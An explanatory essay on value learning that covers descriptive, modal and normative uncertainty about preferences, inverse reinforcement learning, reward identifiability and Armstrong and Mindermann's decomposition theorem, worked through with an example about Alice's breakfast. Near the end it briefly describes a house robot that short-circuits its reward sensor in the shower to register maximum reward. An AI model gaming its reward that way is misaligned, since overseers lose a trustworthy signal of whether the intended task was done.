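# Can evidence tell an AI what people value? Value learning under descriptive and normative uncertainty

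## Three kinds of uncertainty about what people value

Value learning is the problem of estimating what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings and statements, so that an AI system can act on the estimate. It arises because people cannot write down everything they care about as a fixed objective. The people the system acts for are its principals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the task as designing an agent that helps a human maximise a utility function that only the human knows, so the agent has to learn it.

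An assistant can be unsure of what someone values in quite different ways, and evidence that settles one doubt may be useless for another. Much practical work treats these doubts as one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises alignment research for rarely separating values from preferences, and notes that desires and intentions are used as targets as well. Its example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback. The annotators considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and the training then reduced their judgements to a single reward signal, which doesn't distinguish a moral conviction from a passing taste in prose.

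### Alice and the pastry

Alice buys a pastry every morning on her way to work. She has also told her AI assistant that she wants to eat less sugar. The assistant can order her breakfast, and it has to decide what to order.

The assistant does not know whether Alice, as she is now, prefers the pastry to going without. This is descriptive uncertainty, because there is a fact about Alice that the assistant lacks. Her purchases conflict with her statement, and either could mislead. She may like her pastry and have only repeated what people generally say about sugar. Or she may prefer to skip it and give in at the counter. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the harsher case of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

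People often buy something other than what they planned. *Exercise and the Timing of Snack Choice* reports that people were about a third more likely to pick an apple if they chose their snack before a workout rather than after it, and about 39% more likely to pick a brownie if they chose afterwards. The delay was probably not the only cause, because exercise also changes appetite, and people who chose afterwards turned down both snacks far more often.

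The assistant may also wonder whether Alice would still prefer the pastry after a month without it, knowing the health facts. This is modal uncertainty, and it concerns an Alice who does not exist yet and perhaps never will. Experiments can still test parts of it. Many people, including public health agencies, expect a taste for sweetness to fade when the diet gets less sweet. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Cad, Mars and colleagues, 2025) put 180 healthy adults on diets of low, regular or high sweetness for six months and found no difference between the groups in how much they liked sweet taste. Afterwards, the participants drifted back to their old intake of sweet food. In another trial, *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity*, people on a low-sugar diet came to rate puddings as about 40% sweeter than a control group did, but no more or less pleasant. The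 review *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* includes a one-year trial in which people who avoided low-calorie sweeteners ended up liking sweet foods more.

So the assistant has some reason to doubt that a month without pastry would make Alice like it less. It has less reason to draw a conclusion about her preference, because the trials measured liking and averaged it over groups. Alice might like pastry as much as ever and still prefer not to eat it when she considers the health facts.

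Suppose the assistant knew what Alice wants at the counter, what she wants on Sunday evening when she plans her week, and what she would want after the month. It would still have to settle which of these counts as her values when they conflict, and whether her health matters regardless of what she wants. This is normative uncertainty. Economists have long faced this problem, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes some of their methods for handling it. Behavioural economists separate "normative" from "behavioral" preferences, welfare economists leave out choices made under conditions such as addiction, and other writers "launder" preferences to remove biases. Each method requires someone to decide what disqualifies a choice, and the record of choices does not contain that decision. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that expected utility theory, the standard formal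 account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable either.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) puts the point more strongly. A choice might express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to steer the AI, and the paper claims that no amount of further behavioural data resolves the ambiguity, because what a person chose and what they ought to choose are logically distinct. This conflates two questions. Whether Alice bought the pastry on a whim or through a misunderstanding is a fact about Alice, and a conversation with her, or a week of watching her in other shops, might well reveal it. The logical gap is between why she chose it and whether that choice should count, and philosophers disagree about whether anything could be evidence on the second question.

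"Normative" here covers more than morality. EA Forum's *Normative uncertainty* distinguishes moral uncertainty from prudential uncertainty, which is about what is good for oneself, and warns that writers use these terms inconsistently. Alice's breakfast is mostly a prudential matter. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) adds metanormative uncertainty, in which people are unsure both what the right norms are and whether there is any truth about them.

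"Modal uncertainty" is not a settled term either. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, uses it for uncertainty about what could be the case, such as which contingencies might arise and which actions are feasible. Bradley (2017), the published version, refers to "the space of relevant contingencies". The useful sense in value learning is narrower and covers uncertainty about what the principals would prefer under conditions that do not hold. For example, we may not know what Alice would want if she went a month without pastry, even though she clearly could do so. This is closer to what Bradley calls option uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what would happen if someone intervened.

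In another of Bradley's examples, a person deciding between the violin and fencing may have no existing taste to consult, because each would teach them to appreciate a different set of skills. Alice's preferences might likewise depend on how she spends her month. A month on a doctor's orders could leave her with different preferences from a month on holiday with friends who don't eat breakfast. If so, "what she would want after a month without" has no single answer until someone specifies the kind of month.

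### Two earlier divisions

Sotala divides moral uncertainty differently in *Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He was frustrated that people discussed being "uncertain about which theory is right" without explaining what that uncertainty was. Descriptive moral uncertainty is about how to describe one's values most accurately, and resolving it would mean somehow extracting the mental machinery that produces them. Epistemic moral uncertainty is about whether one would reconsider if one knew more, and learning more about the world resolves it. Intrinsic moral uncertainty is about which axioms to endorse when different parts of the mind pull in different directions. Resolving it means tipping the balance of power towards one of the parts, by a persuasive argument or by changing oneself.

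A later forum taxonomy, from 2020, divides "value uncertainty" into four overlapping types. Present uncertainty is about current values and amounts to a curve-fitting problem, since several sets of values could explain the same behaviour. Informational uncertainty is about what a person would value with better knowledge, including knowledge gained from new experiences. Predictive uncertainty is about what they will value later, for good reasons or bad ones. Idealised uncertainty is about what they would value after some process of reflection. The taxonomy separates these types from two situations that only resemble value uncertainty, in which a person has conflicting values or feigns uncertainty in order to bargain.

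| Question about Alice | Kind of uncertainty | Sotala | "Value uncertainty" taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she prefer the pastry now? | Descriptive | Descriptive | Present |
| Would she, knowing the health facts? | Modal | Epistemic | Informational |
| Would she, after long reflection? | Modal | Partly epistemic, partly intrinsic | Idealised |
| Will she, next year? | Modal, as a forecast | No separate place | Predictive |
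| What if she wants both the pastry and the diet? | None: a fact about her | Intrinsic | Value conflict, not uncertainty |
| Which of her wants should count, and does her health matter regardless? | Normative | Intrinsic, in part | No separate place |

All three schemes include current values and at least one category for values under better information. They differ on the last two rows. Sotala's intrinsic question sounds normative ("which axioms *should* I endorse?"), but he resolves it psychologically, by having one faction win. If Alice's appetite finally overcomes her resolve, the conflict is over, but we can still ask whether the right side won.

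A commenter on Sotala's post thought "not finished computing" was a better name for intrinsic uncertainty, and pointed to models of neural decision-making in which some option always wins eventually. Sotala replied that such models seem mostly to predict that a person will act, and that people can act and still be torn about whether they acted rightly. Alice, for example, could buy the pastry every day for years and still be torn. Another commenter said many people would describe moral uncertainty as not knowing which moral theory is true, and could not tell whether Sotala's scheme would count that as epistemic or intrinsic. Sotala suspected that his categories did not "cut reality that well at the joints".

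The 2020 taxonomy excludes the normative question by defining "values" as what a person actually values, or would value with more knowledge, at a later time or after idealisation. This definition leaves no room for the question of whether Alice's health matters regardless of what she values or would value. But the question of which of her wants should count returns with the idealised type, because someone has to choose the idealisation procedure, which specifies how to get from her actual preferences to the ones she would have under better conditions.

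### Rewards, policies and posteriors

Researchers who try to infer values formally represent preferences with a reward function, which gives each state and action a number. A crude reward function for Alice gives 1 to eating the pastry and 0 to walking past, and a rival one swaps the numbers. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each state, or how probably it does it, such as "buy a pastry nine mornings out of ten". The assistant sees only Alice's behaviour, which is a set of samples from her policy. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It requires a human model, which is an assumption about how preferences turn into behaviour, including the mistakes people make.

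In the most common human model, people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Larger mistakes are therefore rarer than smaller ones. If Alice values one option at 1 and the other at 0, she chooses the one she prefers with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and mistakenly chooses the other the rest of the time.

Bayesian updating does the remaining work. The prior is the probability that the assistant gives each reward function before it sees the behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of the behaviour if a given reward function were the true one, and it comes from the human model. The posterior is the probability of each reward function after the behaviour, and it follows from the other two:

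P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

Suppose the assistant takes Alice's statement about sugar seriously and starts with a prior of 0.8 that she prefers to go without and 0.2 that she prefers the pastry. A purchase is about 2.7 times (0.73/0.27) as likely if she prefers the pastry, so each one multiplies the odds of that preference by about 2.7. The posterior probability that she prefers the pastry is 0.40 after one morning and 0.97 after five.

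### Narrow and wrong

In this vocabulary, reducing uncertainty means narrowing the posterior, or concentrating probability on fewer reward functions. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out the posterior is. The assistant starts with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The first purchase raises it to 0.97 because it contradicts the prior, but by the fifth purchase entropy has fallen to 0.18.

The calculation includes no check on whether the most probable answer is true. Suppose that Alice prefers to go without, and buys a pastry nine mornings out of ten only because she passes the bakery hungry. Within a working week the assistant is nearly certain that she prefers the pastry, and more mornings make it more certain. If its human model instead accounts for the temptation, so that she would buy just as often whichever she preferred, her purchases carry no information about her preference. The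 posterior probability that she prefers the pastry then stays at 0.2, which is a less certain but better answer.

Evans and colleagues ran a version of this with a simulated agent that ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. From these three meals, a model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model that didn't allow for it inferred a preference for donuts. The 0.59 is not far above even, and it rises when the researchers give heavy random noise a lower prior probability.

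Errors about what options a person had can do more damage than errors about temptation. Suppose Alice chose the pastry because it was the least sugary thing left on the counter. An assistant that wrongly assumes there was fruit will count her attempt to avoid sugar as evidence that she wants it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the learner is so wrong about the person's options that it updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

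A wrong model of the human can also keep the learner from identifying the true reward. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports a gridworld experiment in which the learner's model was wrong about whether the demonstrator was still learning or had settled behaviour. After observing 181 trajectories, the learner assigned the true reward a probability barely above 4%.

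How much this matters in practice is disputed. The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a person's biases cause less trouble than a learner's false assumptions about them. A learner that knew the person's bias did reasonably well, while one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice regardless did far worse. The human model may not need to be perfect, though. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about how people really behave, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Where those assumptions hold, a better model of Alice's temptations gives a better estimate of what she prefers.

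The same framework can represent normative uncertainty, at least in theory. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent whose utility function depends on which possible world it is in. According to the article, this functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. In its example, the utility function depends on the toss of a coin that someone flips inside a sealed box and then destroys. An agent that expects never to learn the result will act on a fixed half-and-half mixture of the two possible utility functions.

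Suppose, for example, that the assistant gives a probability of one half to the claim that Alice's health matters whatever she wants, and that no observation bears on the claim. It will then always give her health half the weight that the claim would. Whoever chose that probability has therefore settled how much her health counts, and watching Alice at the bakery on more mornings won't change it.

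## How choices become evidence about preferences

Value learning is most likely to succeed when the assistant already has the right human model. Alice still makes mistakes, but she makes them exactly as the assistant assumes, so it can allow for them when it infers her preferences from her purchases. Much of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) concerns this case, which sets an upper limit on what an assistant can learn from observation.

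A learner that only had to behave like Alice could ignore her preferences and copy what she does in each situation, but copying fails when the situation is new. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past sales provide almost no evidence of how drivers would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what drivers want from their cars, then simulated the market under other taxes. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and cut CO₂ emissions. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips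 and used them to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16–24%.

### From perfect choice to noisy choice

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started with a person who never errs. This person moves through an environment, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

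Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the value the person can expect from there on. If Alice always buys the pastry, buying must have at least as high a Q-value as walking past. Each such observation gives an inequality that her reward function has to satisfy. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these inequalities are linear. The reward functions that fit her behaviour therefore form a region with flat sides.

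That region always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which can be found efficiently by linear programming. But this rule is only a convenience, because Alice's purchases don't show that she prefers the pastry by a wide margin.

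Noise in her choices actually helps here. A flawless chooser takes the pastry every day whether she prefers it slightly or enormously. Someone who slips more often when less is at stake reveals, by how often she slips, how much is at stake. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008 onwards, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for randomness in their choices. The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. A person who does this perfectly is "soft-optimal", and chooses each action with probability

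P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. At a high temperature her choices are close to random, and at a low one close to perfect. Many papers use the inverse temperature, β = 1/τ, instead.

The soft-optimal model is close to the Boltzmann-rational model, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) distinguish them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A Boltzmann-rational person rates each action as if all her later choices would be perfect, while a soft-optimal person takes the randomness of her later choices into account. For a single choice with no later consequences, the two models are the same.

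Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, takes the updating that the assistant did on Alice's purchases and applies it to whole records of behaviour. The likelihood of a record is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices. There are usually far too many possible reward functions to list, so the software draws a sample in which each appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. To choose actions, a learner can use the average of the sample. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), Ramachandran and Amir showed that planning with the posterior mean minimises the expected loss from acting on a mistaken reward.

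### Five mornings and a tasting

Suppose now that the assistant starts out neutral about Alice's breakfast. The reward for buying the pastry is either 1 higher or 1 lower than the reward for walking past, with a prior probability of 0.5 for each. With an inverse temperature of 1, as before, she buys with probability 0.73 if the reward is higher and 0.27 if it is lower, so each purchase multiplies the odds that it is higher by e, about 2.72.

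| Purchases in a row | Odds that she prefers the pastry | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.993 |

Each morning she walks past divides the odds by the same factor, so the final odds depend only on how many more times she buys than walks past, not on the order of the mornings. One lapse cancels the evidence from one purchase. In Ng and Russell's original problem, a single lapse would have contradicted the hypothesis.

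With only these two hypotheses, however, an assistant that sees Alice buy on nine mornings out of ten becomes almost certain of +1, even though a person with that reward would buy only about seven times in ten. An assistant that allows any reward difference can match her actual rate. Under this human model, the difference equals the log-odds of buying, so a long-run rate of 90% corresponds to a difference of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

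The same idea works when Alice compares things instead of acting. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that she picks option A over option B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

so the log-odds of her choice again equal the difference in reward. These differences add up along a chain. If she picks a croissant over a bun 73% of the time, and a bun over an apple 73% of the time, both differences are 1, and the model predicts that she will pick a croissant over an apple 88% of the time. An assistant could check that at a tasting. If she picked the croissant only 60% of the time, no set of rewards would fit all three results and the human model would be wrong.

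Comparisons can cover whole stretches of behaviour, in which case r(A) is the total reward along the stretch. Learning from comparisons also takes less computation than learning from demonstrations, because the learner only has to add up rewards instead of working out the best plan under every candidate reward function. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) uses comparisons to extend Bayesian IRL from small problems with hand-picked features to control tasks with image inputs. Developers also use the Bradley–Terry formula to train language models on human ratings.

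### What a correct model leaves open

Because buying breakfast has consequences later in the morning, observing Alice on more mornings cannot settle why she buys a pastry. She may enjoy eating it, or she may buy it only because she dislikes being hungry at her desk at ten o'clock. On the first account, buying has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0. On the second, buying has a reward of 0 and being full at ten has a reward of 1/γ, which is worth 1 at the time of purchase after discounting by γ. Both accounts give the same probability of buying on every morning.

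This is an instance of reward shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, which researchers call a potential, and define a new reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The person collects the potential of the state she enters and gives up that of the state she leaves. In Alice's case Φ is −1/γ for being full and 0 for every other state. To see that the new reward leaves soft-optimal behaviour unchanged, set the temperature to 1. The value of a state is then

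V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Suppose the new Q-values are the old ones minus the potential, Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting the same number from every action's Q-value lowers the value of the state by that number, so Ṽ(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Put this into the equation for Q-values:

r̃(s, a) + γE[Ṽ(s′)] = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′)] − γE[Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The two terms in Φ(s′) cancel, leaving Q̃(s, a), as supposed. The equation has only one solution, so these are the correct Q-values for the new reward. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state, and Φ(s) cancels in those differences. Alice therefore behaves identically under r and r̃.

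Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any soft-optimal policy and any assignment of values to the states, exactly one reward function produces both. Behaviour therefore determines the reward except for one free number per state. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts and leaves n numbers free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour does not determine the rewards of anything the person never encounters.

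Comparisons can be more informative than behaviour on this point. The potentials along any path cancel, except those of the first and last states. Two endless paths that start in the same place therefore get the same adjustment, and comparing them reveals nothing about Φ. Two short clips that end in different places get different adjustments. If Alice compares "eating a pastry" with "walking past", her answer distinguishes between the two accounts of her breakfast if she judges each clip only by what happens in it, but not if she also considers how hungry she would be afterwards.

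The other ambiguity is between the scale of the rewards and the temperature. Multiplying every reward and the temperature by the same positive number also multiplies every Q-value by that number. The choice probabilities don't change, because they depend only on Q/τ. If Alice buys nine times in ten, for example, the reward difference is 2.2 at temperature 1 and 22 at temperature 10. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the problem in competitive games, where an observer cannot distinguish a highly rational player with little at stake from an erratic one with a great deal at stake.

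The usual remedy is to fix either the temperature or the overall size of the rewards by convention. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) set the temperature to 1 in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* and report rewards in the resulting units. Virk and colleagues fix the overall size of the rewards and then estimate the temperature. They find that even if the chosen size is wrong, the rewards are still in the right proportions. An assistant could therefore learn that Alice cares twice as much about taste as about price without knowing how much she cares about either.

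### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer in the intended use. Not knowing whether a constant has been added to all of Alice's rewards is harmless whenever the question is what to do, since she receives the constant whatever happens. Not knowing the scale of her rewards is harmless when the assistant is only choosing her breakfast, because the best breakfast is the same at any scale. It is harmful when the assistant has to weigh her breakfast against something outside her reward function, such as the nuisance of interrupting her to ask, or a colleague's lunch on a shared budget.

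Shaping is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. It changes the total reward over a whole course of behaviour only by the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Van der Laan and colleagues use this fact to treat the logarithm of each observed choice probability as the reward. At a buying rate of 73%, that gives −0.31 for buying and −1.31 for walking past. These numbers are probably not Alice's real rewards, but they correctly measure how much better one policy is for her than another. The assistant could work out how much she would lose by having the pastry only half the time, without knowing why she buys it.

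Suppose Alice's office starts serving a free breakfast at ten. If she buys the pastry because she enjoys it, her reason hasn't changed, and the model still predicts that she buys it 73% of the time. If she buys it to avoid being hungry, she will now be full at ten either way and becomes indifferent, so the model predicts 50%. The free breakfast can therefore help distinguish two reward functions that no number of ordinary mornings could separate. An assistant that had settled on the wrong one would now order badly for her.

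This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, including new ones. Their rewards depend on the whole transition, including the state in which the person ends up. Shaped that way, the first account would include a penalty of 1 for walking past the bakery and ending up full, which would keep Alice buying. But that transition never happened before the office served breakfast, and Skalse and colleagues note that behaviour places no constraint on the rewards of transitions that cannot occur. The problem comes from using a reward that fits the old consequences where the same actions have new ones.

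### Watching the same person elsewhere

The assistant can avoid its mistake if it observes Alice after a change that would expose it. Suppose the free breakfast begins and her purchases fall from 73% to 62%. The log-odds of buying are now about 0.5, so half of the original difference came from the pastry and half from not being hungry. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that choices in different environments are independent given the reward, so the assistant can combine the observations from before and after the change by multiplying their likelihoods.

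Cao and colleagues prove the general result that an observer who knows the soft-optimal policies for one reward function in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to an added constant. Their proof assumes that the observer knows the temperature, which fixes the reward's scale. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the exact condition for "sufficiently different" in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same function in both.

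Alice's two offices do not quite meet that condition. They separate the pastry from the hunger, but not how much she likes the walk to work from how much she likes the hours at her desk, because she does both every day whatever she buys. The assistant would need a third situation in which she could linger on the street or go straight in. Environments that are almost alike also cause trouble, because small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the inferred reward.

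Observing Alice's choices under a different discount factor can help reveal why she buys a pastry, as can observing them in a different environment. Suppose her discount factor, γ, falls from 0.9 to 0.45. If she enjoys the pastry itself, she still buys it 73% of the time. If she buys it to avoid hunger later, that benefit counts for half as much and the rate falls to 62%. This result is easier to prove than to use, because the observer needs either an event that changes Alice's patience but not her tastes, or a second person with the same tastes but different patience. The observer must also know both discount factors. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, since estimating it from choices requires further assumptions or data.

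Amin and Singh study an observer who can choose the environments in which an agent acts. Their agents make no errors, but the agents' behaviour never reveals the units of reward. Amin and Singh argue that this part of the ambiguity is superficial, like the difference between dollars and cents. They call the rest "experimental" unidentifiability, because further experiments can remove it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y somewhat less and pass through it when y lies on the way. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which also gives some information about the relative size of the two rewards.

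Amin and Singh show that an observer who can set up any environment needs very few experiments to infer an agent's relative rewards. The observer first compares states in pairs to find the agent's best and worst. The observer then offers the agent a choice between staying in an intermediate state and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For example, if Alice is indifferent between a bun and a gamble with a 60% chance of a croissant and a 40% chance of an apple, the bun's reward lies 60% of the way from the apple's to the croissant's. Each experiment tests many states at once and halves the remaining range, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the desired precision.

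The authors concede that no one can rearrange a person's world that freely, so they also tested an observer who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had 0. With a single maze, even the best estimate was off by more than 5 on at least one square. For several mazes, they prove that choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible works nearly as well as the best possible plan.

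All these results assume that the person has the same reward function in every environment. This assumption is natural for an agent in a maze but less safe for Alice. If free breakfasts turn ten o'clock into a social occasion, or a month of them changes what she likes, the assistant will treat the change in her preferences as evidence about her old ones.

### The same problem in economics

Economists derived the same model from different assumptions. In dynamic discrete choice, which Rust applied in 1987 to the replacement of bus engines, people always choose the option that is best for them, but each option's reward includes a random shock that they see before choosing and the observer doesn't. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, the probability that an option is best is given exactly by the exponential formula of maximum-entropy IRL. Kang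 (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models produce the same behaviour from the same rewards, so no record of states and choices could distinguish them. When people give no weight to the future, both reduce to the standard economic model of a single choice, which for two options is Bradley–Terry.

The shaping ambiguity has been familiar in economics since at least 2002, when Magnac and Thesmar proved a version of it. The usual response in that field is to declare the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. This is enough to recover everything else:

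1. The log-odds of each action against the anchor give the differences between their Q-values.
2. The anchor's known reward, together with how often people choose it, gives an equation with a single solution for the value of every state.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows from each Q-value leaves the immediate reward.

In Rust's application, the anchor is the option of replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher can look up. Often no such figure is available, and researchers set the reward of doing nothing to zero. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is fair while the environment stays fixed, but Alice's case shows that it can fail when the environment changes. If the assistant sets the reward of walking past to zero, and also the reward of sitting at her desk, whether she is full or hungry,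 it rules out hunger as a motive. It will then predict that she keeps buying at 73% after the free breakfasts begin, although her earlier behaviour supports 73% no more than 50%.

The two fields also disagree about what the noise is, and this affects what the assistant should order. Economists assume that Alice would rather not have a pastry on the 27% of mornings when she walks past, so an assistant that always orders one goes against her wishes about twice a week. IRL researchers usually treat those mornings as slips, which means the assistant should order the pastry every day. Her purchases fit both readings equally well, so "knowing the human model" has to include knowing which reading is true.

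If the assistant does know that, and Alice's tastes do not change, then after observing her in enough different circumstances, its only remaining descriptive uncertainty is an added constant, and also a choice of units if it does not know her temperature. It can work out what will remain uncertain before she has bought anything.

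## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

The results so far assume that the assistant already knows the human model. Nobody can give it a complete one, because psychologists do not know exactly how Alice's wants, habits and lapses combine at the bakery counter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the assistant cannot infer both what she wants and how she errs from her behaviour alone, however long it watches her. Any behaviour fits any preferences, given a suitable account of the person's mistakes. They also argue that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

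### Any reward fits any policy

Their observer starts with a great deal of knowledge. It knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, including what she would do in states she will never enter. It can already predict everything she does, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It only has to split the policy into a reward function R and a human model, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and write as p. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. The pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy if

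p(R) = π

One decomposition of Alice's policy combines a reward for eating pastry with a planner that gets her what she wants. Another combines a reward for avoiding sugar with a planner that makes her give in whenever she smells baking.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, only planners that could not produce π from any reward function.

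Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" decompositions, which fit any policy and give no insight into the person.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and buys pastries anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does in each state, 0 for anything else | She wants only to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds |
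| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything except what she does, and always fails |

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both parts negated, and the same trick works on any decomposition. Define the planner −p as the one that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

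(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Every decomposition therefore has a counterpart with the opposite reward function. If (p, R) correctly describes Alice, (−p, −R) predicts her behaviour equally well, but an assistant that relied on (−p, −R) would try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

### Alice and her mirror image

After five purchases, the assistant was almost certain that Alice prefers the pastry, but that calculation fixed her inverse temperature β at 1. Suppose the assistant is also unsure whether β is 1 or −1. A person with a negative β chooses the worse option more often than the better one. The probability that Alice buys depends only on β multiplied by the reward for buying relative to walking past, so a reward of +1 with a β of 1 gives the same probability as a reward of −1 with a β of −1. If the assistant starts with equal probabilities for the four combinations of reward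 and β, five purchases change them as follows.

| Reward for buying | Inverse temperature | Probability of each purchase | Prior | Posterior after five purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.497 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.497 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.003 |

The assistant has learned that the reward and the inverse temperature have the same sign, but the probability that Alice prefers the pastry is still 0.5, as it was before the purchases. Each purchase multiplies the odds between the top two rows by 0.73/0.73, or 1, and each morning she walks past also leaves the odds unchanged.

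A sensible assistant would think it unlikely that Alice is perverse. If it gives a prior of 0.99 to an inverse temperature of 1, the probability that she prefers the pastry rises to 0.98 after five purchases and approaches 0.99 as they continue. It can't exceed 0.99 because that is the assistant's prior confidence that Alice is roughly rational, and her purchases can't raise that confidence.

Observing Alice in other environments does not help either. The free office breakfast could distinguish a taste for pastry from a dislike of hunger, but Alice and her mirror image behave identically before and after it begins. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore distinguish this ambiguity from the experimental kind that Amin and Singh showed how to remove. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites both Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and Cao and colleagues' work for the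 claim that observers generally cannot identify rewards robustly from demonstrations. However, the two results differ in that a second environment can resolve the ambiguity Cao and colleagues studied, while the one between Alice and her mirror image remains however many environments are observed.

### What a wrong guess can cost

An assistant that cannot tell which reward function is right also cannot count on finding a policy that does tolerably under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which is about robots whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and registers the maximum reward. If any error is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reward comes from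 the shower or from baking cakes.

The theorem concerns regret, which is the gap between the best total reward anyone could have achieved and the total that a policy does achieve. Here π is the assistant's policy, not Alice's, and V is the expected total:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

The proof pairs each reward function with its inverse. Whatever the assistant does, its total under −R is the negative of its total under R, so the two totals cancel when we add the regrets:

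Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = V*(R) + V*(−R)

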